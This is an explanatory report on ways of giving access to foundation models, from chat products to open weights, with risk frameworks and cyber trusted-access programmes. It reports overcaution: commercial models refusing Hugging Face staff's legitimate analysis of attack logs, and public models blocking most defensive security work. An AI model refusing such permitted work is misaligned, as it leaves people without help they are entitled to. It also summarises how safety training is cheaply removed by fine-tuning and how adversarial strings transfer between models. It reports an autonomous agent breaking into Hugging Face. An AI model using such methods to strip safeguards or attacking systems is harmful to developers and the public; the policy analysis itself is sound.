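# Possible new ways of giving access to foundation models, and whether they offer more benefit for less risk

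## How do people get access to foundation models today, and why look for other ways?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that let it process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it.

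Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish the model (datasets, code and weights) from the system that people use, which may add a user interface, content moderation and usage logs. This distinction matters for safeguards, the measures that stop harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are in the surrounding system, such as monitoring, account bans and classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block certain kinds of requests or answers. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the safeguards in the surrounding system.

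An access mode is an arrangement that determines who may use a model, which parts or capabilities they can use, through what interface, and under what conditions.

### What each arrangement allows

People who use a chat product type into a website or app and read the answer. They cannot alter the model, and often cannot tell what produced the text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that passes the input through a hidden procedure, which may involve pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. The provider also sets the terms of access. For example, MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) that Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its paid Claude plans for two weeks in June 2026 and required usage credits after that.

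An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. It suits people who want to build on a model or test it systematically. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) used a program to send identical messages to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 through their vendors' public APIs, asking each model to write the weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. The experimenters could set how hard each model reasoned, cap the length of its answers, leave out the standing instructions known as a system prompt, withhold all tools, and save every request and response verbatim. They could not access the weights of the two large models.

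Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour or adds skills. With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies examples, and the developer runs the training on its machines and keeps the altered model. OpenAI has long offered such a service and is now closing it. In May 2026 it told developers that organisations new to the service could no longer start training jobs. According to the company's e-mail, which a customer posted under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can train until 6 January 2027, and their finished models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

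In a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people who meet some condition, and they run the model on their own machines. On Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish models, users often need only agree to share a username and e-mail address, though *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also records models that require further information or acceptance of specific terms. The developer of SAGE Celer 2.6, a family of language models, requires organisations to satisfy deployment, security and policy reviews before they may host one of the larger versions themselves, according to the *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026).

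Anyone can download an open-weight model. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Users can fine-tune such a model as they like, feed it confidential data that never leaves their own machines, and keep the same version for as long as they want. But most people can't afford the hardware to run a large one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. However, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained to imitate it) runs on a personal computer.

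A fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation, so outsiders can check what a model learned from and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the example of EleutherAI, a research collective that published its GPT-J and GPT-Neo language models together with the Pile, a large training dataset. Most models called "open source" are much less open than this. Meta, for instance, restricts the use of its Llama models through their licences and withholds the training code.

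### Scales from closed to open

Solaiman's paper also supplied the scale that later papers draw on. It places generative systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, and the less control the developer has over risk. Staged release, however, describes a schedule rather than a form of access, and a developer can stage a hosted model as well as a downloadable one. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Solaiman treated gating as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download.

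In December 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a version with seven levels. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, numbered them as follows:

- Level 0: fully closed
- Level 1: publication of a technical paper
- Level 2: a query API, which returns only the model's output
- Level 3: a modular API, which also shows researchers something of the model's components or training
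- Level 4: gated download
- Level 5: non-gated download
- Level 6: fully open

A working group then rated six kinds of risk at each level. The rating for malicious use starts at low and rises to low-medium for the query API, medium for the modular API, medium-high for both gated and ungated downloads, and high for full openness. The group based its ratings on interviews, a survey and its own judgement. The ratings leave out benefits, so they cannot show that a lower-risk level is the better choice overall.

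Bengio and colleagues adapted the version now in circulation from a 2024 table by Rishi Bommasani. It too has seven rows: fully closed; hosted access through a single application (their example is the image generator Midjourney v7); API access (Claude 4); API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5); downloadable weights (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1); weights, data and code under a licence that restricts use (BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience project); and the same without restrictions. People often call the first four "closed". Even specialists classify some models differently; Brammer had put BLOOM among the fully open models. The 2026 table distinguishes using a model from modifying it more clearly than earlier tables did. But it has no row for staged release, gated downloads or an API for researchers, and several of the newer proposals take those forms.

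### What a developer can take back

On each of these scales, the step from API access to a downloadable model matters more than any other. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, change it for everyone at once, and switch it off. Anthropic changed the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 after release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the update substantially reduces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. OpenAI set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for a batch of older models, including several audio and search versions of GPT-4o, in an e-mail posted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*.

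Nobody can do this to weights that strangers have downloaded. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Safeguards inside the weights do not last long either. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. The same survey notes that Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, so hosting a model does not guarantee that its safeguards will hold, but the host can then fix the flaw or shut down the service.

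Screening who can download a model does little to restore the developer's control once one recipient breaks the rules. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. Solaiman calls this kind of gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, but grants that it makes sharing somewhat harder.

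The host's advantage is partly theoretical. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* claims only that closed developers can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access, and little public information exists on how well they monitor use in practice. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

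Each of the host's powers has a drawback for users. If the host monitors use, someone else may see their requests. If it updates the model without notice during a scientific study, the researchers are no longer studying the same model, and if it shuts the model down, the study ends. Solaiman and colleagues count a stable version, free adaptation and control over sensitive data among the chief benefits of running a model locally, but they also warn that malicious users can run one unmonitored. These benefits and this risk both arise because users have the model file. This is why there is interest in arrangements that might give users some of the same benefits while leaving the developer able to correct a mistake.

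### The search for something in between

In *Beyond “Release” vs. “Not Release”*, published in October 2021, the researcher Girish Sastry criticized debate about foundation models for relying on a distinction between "release" and "not release". He suggested that there might be a "vast and underexplored design space" and called on universities to study it as a distinct research problem. The short essay doesn't test any options, but it names many that developers and researchers have since tried to build. A system could have layers of trust, like the role-based permissions used in computer security. Researchers could submit analyses to run on a model remotely, as some already do with health records. An isolated, highly protected part of the system could sit on the user's own hardware. If models turned out to consist of separable experts, users might get access to only some of them.

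Sastry cited a forthcoming chapter by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, which gave the field its main term. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them the weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) starts by noting that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that anyone can copy. Earlier discussion had focused on which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argues that selective withholding can't work for a dual-use capability, one that serves both protective and harmful ends, because users know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't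 generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Structured access separates the tool from the file, as a keycard opens certain rooms without handing over the building. It needs two sorts of control. Use controls settle who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 API was an early case. OpenAI generally allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case, and it could monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules. (Brammer later applied the phrase to the gradual release of GPT-2. Shevlane had excluded that case, since people who downloaded GPT-2 faced no control on modification.)

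The chapter also describes options beyond a plain API. Developers could vet and carry out modifications on a customer's behalf, or run an outside researcher's interpretability tool and send back the results. They could also encrypt the weights of a locally installed model so that it performs well only with a secret key, though Shevlane expected control over software on other people's computers to be "an uphill struggle". Shevlane also raises the obvious objection that these arrangements centralise power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. The reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing weights lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. That reply depends on institutions that did not exist in 2022.

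Two years later, people from rival camps endorsed a similar view. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gathered experts in Bellagio, Italy, including staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), the eighteen signatories agreed that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to treat the release of weights as an ideological contest between supporters and opponents of openness. They expected open and closed models to coexist, and saw the practical question as where to draw lines in particular cases. They wanted developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For a small number of models, mostly future ones, they recommended "precautionary friction", such as structured access or a staged release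 that widens access gradually. One of their seventeen open questions asks how to expand the range of mitigations beyond yes-or-no choices about release and weights.

The signatories spoke only for themselves, and companies still differ in their preferences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Even so, it is now common for a company to release some models openly and restrict others. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 through an API and gives gpt-oss away. The developer of SAGE Celer 2.6 publishes the weights of its smallest version, licenses the middle one, and keeps a waiting list for API access to the largest. Shevlane pointed out about GPT-2 that size is a crude basis for deciding which versions to release, because a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well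 as harmful ones.

### Four choices

A single scale from closed to open cannot describe some of the access arrangements now in use. In September 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that the previous pair share the same capabilities and that only Fable 5 includes classifiers that can decline requests. Any of the scales above would put both models at the same level.

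In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) described release through four questions rather than a single scale: what to release, to whom, when, and how. By "how" they meant mainly upkeep after release, such as channels for reporting faults. They also noted that a developer could let researchers work with a model's weights without handing them over, by hosting the weights in an environment it controls. The interface is therefore a separate choice, and an access mode comes down to four decisions: who gets in, which part or capability they reach, through which interface, and when. The interface deserves particular care because it largely determines whether the developer can reverse a mistake in the other three.

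The table compares the main candidates on these four choices. Managed access is the biosecurity term for access that depends on a tool's risk level and on whether the user has been verified as legitimate. Sealed deployment relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read it.

| Candidate | Who | What part or capability | Interface | When |
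|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked | Stronger models or looser safeguards | Chat product or API | After vetting, until the provider revokes it |
| Managed access to biological models | Anyone for low-risk tools, verified scientists for risky ones | Biological models and data | Download or hosted service, depending on risk | After a check that matches the risk |
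| Deep research access | Approved researchers | The model's internals, without a copy of the weights | Research API | For an agreed project |
| Hosted modification | Customers | A version altered to their needs | Fine-tuning API | While the developer supports the base model |
| Sealed on-premises deployment | Organisations with their own hardware | Use of the model, with unreadable weights | Trusted execution environment | While the developer's authorisation lasts |
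| Open weights without hazardous knowledge | Anyone | Everything except the dangerous capability | Download | Permanently |
| Staged release | Wider groups at each step | More parts or capabilities at each step | Any, often changing between steps | Step by step, with observation in between |

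## How can one tell whether one way of giving access is better than another?

An access mode helps some people and gives others a chance to do harm. Comparing two modes means asking who would gain and who would lose, and by how much, if one replaced the other. The answer depends partly on what people can already do, since access to a model adds little danger or benefit if attackers and researchers can get it elsewhere.

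### Benefits and risks

Six benefits come up repeatedly in arguments about access:

- **Outside evaluation.** People who do not work for the developer can look for faults and check its claims.
- **Research.** Some work on AI itself needs the weights, and work in other fields often needs a model that stays the same from one experiment to the next.
- **Adaptation.** Users can fit a model to a language or profession that its developer neglected.
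- **Privacy.** Hospitals and banks may be unable to send their records to another company.
- **Independence from a supplier.** A user who holds a copy need not fear a refusal, a price rise or a shutdown.
- **Spread of economic gains.** Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that published weights help small firms and poorer countries take part in a market that a few rich companies would otherwise dominate. (Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.)

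Misuse is the most discussed risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how published weights make misuse easier. An attacker can remove filters in the surrounding code, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting a single line. An attacker can also fine-tune the model for a harmful task, or use the weights to search for strings of characters that make it obey harmful requests. Strings that researchers found with two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so publishing one model can weaken the safeguards of others.

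A second risk is the spread of unfixed flaws. Products built on the same model share its faults, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a repair. Seger and colleagues point out that some users have a reason to keep the old version, because a safety update often removes an ability, whereas an ordinary software patch usually improves the program for its owner. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets had this effect.

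Closed models can also be stolen or leaked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a stolen closed model would on average be more capable than open models, and the thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. Some of the protections against theft, such as secure hardware supply chains, would probably take years to build. An arrangement that stores copies of the weights at more sites gives thieves more opportunities to steal them.

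Restricting access also carries risks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists surveillance of users, discriminatory refusals, censorship, sudden withdrawal and political capture of the provider.

People also disagree about how much each item matters. In a blog post after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that when effects are ambiguous or hard to quantify, people rely on the benefits or risks in the area they care about most. But people with the same priorities can still disagree. Among those who put safety first, some favour open models because more people can find the faults, and others oppose them because anyone can remove the safeguards, a dispute that is partly about facts.

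### Which benefits need published weights?

Seger and colleagues took each benefit that people claim for openness, asked whether it carries over from open-source software to foundation models, and then looked for another arrangement that could provide it at less risk. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, but their method is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion.

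Some benefits do not require full openness. Much evaluation involves sending a model questions and studying the answers, which an API allows. People can also benefit from a system they never use. For example, a few designated scientists could run a drug-discovery model, and everyone could have access to the drugs. Openness did least for public control over AI policy. Publishing weights gives developers around the world more influence, but it does not give the public a say in decisions about AI. Seger and colleagues thought citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation would do more.

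Three benefits of openness were harder to replace. The first was the discovery of new uses for a model, which Seger and colleagues call integration progress. It gains most from openness because anyone can experiment without asking permission. Developers could instead accept plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services, or let only vetted firms download the model, but then somebody has to approve each plugin or firm. The second was wide participation in building AI, because people learn by taking models apart. The third was fault-finding by outsiders who have all the materials. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in API credits as prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had not already noticed. Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much working through an API limits outside testers, and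 they concede that their alternatives for driving progress "do not necessarily cover all losses".

Unlike open weights, the alternatives also make outsiders depend on the developer for access. A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones. Even a fair-minded developer steers research when it decides what outsiders may examine, and outsiders may not know enough about a secret model to ask for the right kind of access. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that an independent body should decide which researchers get access.

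### How much risk does a release add?

This method identifies benefits that other arrangements can supply, but it does not measure the risk of publishing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step framework for assessing this risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper applies the framework to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws, and fake sexual images of real people.

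1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Those searching for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. Those making the images are mostly individuals or online groups who target acquaintances or public figures.
2. **Establish the risk that exists without open models.** Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them.
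3. **Establish the existing defences.** Organisations layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders who report flaws. Online platforms cooperate to take down known images.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They found clear evidence for images. People had fine-tuned open models to depict particular individuals, non-experts could use the results, and there were real victims.
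5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** Defenders can run the same models on their own software. Image models are much harder to contain, because many run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can still act against the images and against models made specially to produce them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis of software flaws assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them.

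They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They then applied the same steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be correct, but on its own it cannot show that open models increased the danger.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. An open model may add a lot compared with a web search, less compared with a hosted model whose safeguards often fail, and almost nothing compared with an equally good open model that is already available. The result also goes out of date. The finding on software flaws is from early 2024. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), frontier models can now find flaws at a scale that used to require large teams of skilled researchers. Steps 4 and 6 would therefore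 need new answers today. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

Tse and colleagues would also require developers to test what a capable attacker could get out of the weights after fine-tuning, not only the model as released, and to test again whenever the training data, tools or form of release change materially. Small increases in risk also compound, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises too. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, every one may look acceptable, yet fifteen releases double the risk.

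Kapoor and colleagues did not present their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### Who can use a model in practice?

Comparing two ways of giving access requires an estimate of who will be able to use the model under each. Solaiman and colleagues argue that the release decision only partly determines this, because people also need the money to run a model (resourcing), the skill to operate it (technical usability), and a model that does what they want (utility).

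Cost is often decisive. By their calculation, in early 2025 anyone who wanted to run the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 needed eight Nvidia H200 processors, which together cost about $256,000, plus servers. DeepSeek also offered the model through its own API for $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $30 for GPT-4. For most people the cheap API mattered more than the free weights. The largest open models have since become harder to run. Commey notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors) for its Kimi K3 model.

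A simple chat window makes a model usable by people with no technical training, including attackers with little skill. Utility varies even between models released in the same way. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3 both have open weights, but Solaiman and colleagues list eight languages for Llama 3.1 and more than seventy for DeepSeek v3.

A hosted model can also be easy to access but useless for a particular job. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. The commercial models they tried first refused the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. One company's account can't show how often such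 refusals happen, and the company did not name the providers whose models refused.

Cost and difficulty keep out some attackers as well as some legitimate users. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they warn that such a group can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which others can then run without repeating the work.

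### A worked comparison

Suppose 20,000 defenders would each gain 1 unit of benefit from a model, and 100 attackers would each use it to do H units of harm. The developer can publish the model, block everyone, or verify users with a check that admits 80% of the defenders and 3% of the attackers.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 20,000 | 100H | 20,000 − 100H |
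| Verification | 16,000 | 3H | 16,000 − 3H |
| Blocking everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Verification beats open access when 16,000 − 3H is greater than 20,000 − 100H, which means H must be above about 41. It beats blocking everyone when 3H is less than 16,000, so H must be below about 5,333. Between those two values, verification is the best of the three. If H is lower, open access is best because attackers do too little harm to justify turning away 4,000 defenders. If H is higher, blocking everyone is best because the three attackers who pass verification would do more harm than the verified defenders do good.

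The range is wide because the imaginary check is good. If it let through 30% of attackers instead of 3%, verification would be best only between about 57 and 533. (The next question is how well real verification programmes perform.)

Suppose some people can get an equally good model elsewhere. An attacker with a substitute does the same harm under all three arrangements, so that harm doesn't affect the comparison. Neither does the benefit from a defender with a substitute. If people with substitutes are spread evenly among those the check admits and those it refuses, the range changes as follows.

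| Who has an equal substitute | Verification is best when H is between |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41 and 5,333 |
| Half of the attackers | 82 and 10,667 |
| Half of the defenders | 21 and 2,667 |
| Half of each group | 41 and 5,333 |

The case for open access is stronger when attackers have substitutes for the model, and weaker when defenders do. If both groups have them equally, the stakes halve but the ranking of the access options stays the same.

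The comparison changes more when substitutes are spread unevenly between attackers and defenders. If the 97 attackers whom the check refuses can all get an equal model elsewhere, but the 4,000 refused defenders can't, open access yields 20,000 − 3H. This is better than verification at every value of H, because the check turns away defenders without stopping any attackers. If instead the refused defenders have a substitute and the attackers have none, open access yields 16,000 − 100H, and verification is better whenever attackers do any harm. So a developer that wants to justify a verification scheme needs to know which of the people it turns away can get an equal model elsewhere.

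Commey's model adds time to this reasoning by assuming that each group acquires substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, so the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders still lack a substitute after one year. Using those shares in the invented example changes the range to roughly 53 to 6,850. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get a comparable model, so they gain almost the full benefit of a public release. A mixed group of attackers therefore needs a separate calculation for each type.

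Commey also compared four release policies, including controlled access and open weights with default safeguards, across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Each policy was best in some combinations, and open weights with default safeguards was best most often, in 43.6% of all combinations. But these proportions depended heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The model is more useful for showing which inputs can change the ranking, because the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

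### Which quantities have people measured?

Researchers know the price of hardware and API access fairly well, and they have shown how cheaply someone can remove a model's trained refusals. They have also begun to measure what defenders gain. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let a few big American companies use a frontier model that its terms closed to firms from China and Russia. The companies with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to the excluded firms. This is evidence of a benefit, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and removing a flaw does not necessarily prevent an attack.

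*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that when only a few organisations can run a model, outsiders cannot easily evaluate its false alarms or the quality of its patches. They also cannot tell whether the model reduced the total work of securing software or merely moved that work to the software's maintainers.

Estimates of how many attackers there are, how much harm each would do, and how many would get past a check are mostly guesses. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute, how many attackers would need an easy public release to act, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, acknowledges that levels of access are difficult to justify or calibrate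 without rigorous threat models for each field.

For biological attacks, researchers have relied on forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts expected two measures together to bring the risk back close to the baseline. First, frontier developers would keep their weights closed and add protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. Second, major economies would require companies that synthesise genetic material to screen their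 customers and orders. The forecast therefore does not show how much closing the weights alone would reduce the risk.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts this at 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A few experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

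Forecasts can be far off even when someone can check the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The median virologist predicted 30% for participants with only the internet and 40% for those who also had a language model. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, were much closer at 8% and 16%, but they still overestimated the effect of the models.

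Rare catastrophes make such errors far more important. In the invented example, H is an average. Suppose that an attacker usually does 10 units of harm but has a small chance of causing a disaster worth 10 million. If that chance is one in a million, H is about 20 and open access is best. If it is one in 10,000, H is about 1,010 and verification is best. If it is one in 1,000, H is about 10,010 and the developer should block everyone. A modest error about a tiny probability can therefore change which option is best, and such an error is slow to correct through experience. Even at one in 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 100 attackers causes the disaster, so open access would usually look harmless even though it was the wrong choice.

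An average also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain, moderate one, though many people would give up more to avoid the enormous loss. Commey's model does not settle how much more, because it takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input. The sums in the invented example also leave out the value of being able to change course. A developer that begins with verification can still publish the weights if it learns that H is about 10, but one that publishes first and then learns that H is about 10,000 cannot block the attackers who already have a copy.

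## Can powerful cybersecurity abilities be reserved for verified defenders?

Whether verification is better than open access depends largely on how well the check separates defenders from attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have run such checks in cybersecurity since the first half of 2026.

Refusing harmful cybersecurity requests is not enough, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. When a request doesn't show its purpose, the provider has to look at who is asking. For example, an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software (a vulnerability), to break into a system. A defender may write the same exploit to prove that the flaw is real, or to check that a patch (a correction to the software) has closed it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity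 work.

### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal to give cyber defenders better access than attackers, calls this strategy differential access and describes three versions of it:

- Promote access: the developer makes a model widely available, sometimes by publishing the weights, and may offer defenders early access or money to use it. This suits abilities that carry little risk.
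- Manage access: the developer checks its customers and controls which abilities each of them can use. This suits medium risks, but it takes more administration and slows adoption. The paper therefore suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- Deny by default: only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the model. At the extreme, only the developer and governments can. In one of the paper's examples, the operator of such a model carries out simulated attacks for other organisations, which learn about their weaknesses without ever using the model.

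Developers can mix these approaches, and the right one depends on the model's abilities, the defender and the goal. In general, the more capable the model, the more competent a defender must be to receive it. This could exclude critical services with weak security teams. Denying access to everyone is also risky, because attackers could use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model or build their own, leaving defenders without comparable tools.

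### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began checking security users' identities in February 2026, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. By May the scheme had three levels of access, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software and testing patches. OpenAI still blocked them from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or attacking other people's systems.

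The third level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI gave it to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure, who had to pass stronger verification. They could use it for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and for red teaming, in which a group plays an attacker.

OpenAI published examples of how the answers differed. When a user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in popular web software, the default model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system runs an affected version. The trusted-access version wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to use the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing so and tested it on a local server, even though the user's one-sentence request for the live test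 contained no evidence of permission to attack that target. At this level, OpenAI relies on vetting the customer beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which provides GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and develop exploits, and to refuse less often.

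OpenAI tested how often each model would answer advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test because the model was still trained to refuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. These figures measure how permissive each model is, but not whether the extra answers would help defenders more than attackers, which depends on who is asking.

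Defenders who only have Daybreak Blue still have a strong tool. On an OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes lost points because its reports were short. On one benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better, but on a harder one Sol did best within the standard step limit.

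The gap between the tiers may now be wider. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. In May, by contrast, OpenAI said it had not meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so defenders without it mainly lacked permission to use abilities the general model already had. Wrongly denying defenders GPT-6 Cyber does more harm because it leaves them with a less capable model.

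### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's initial approach was close to denial by default. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

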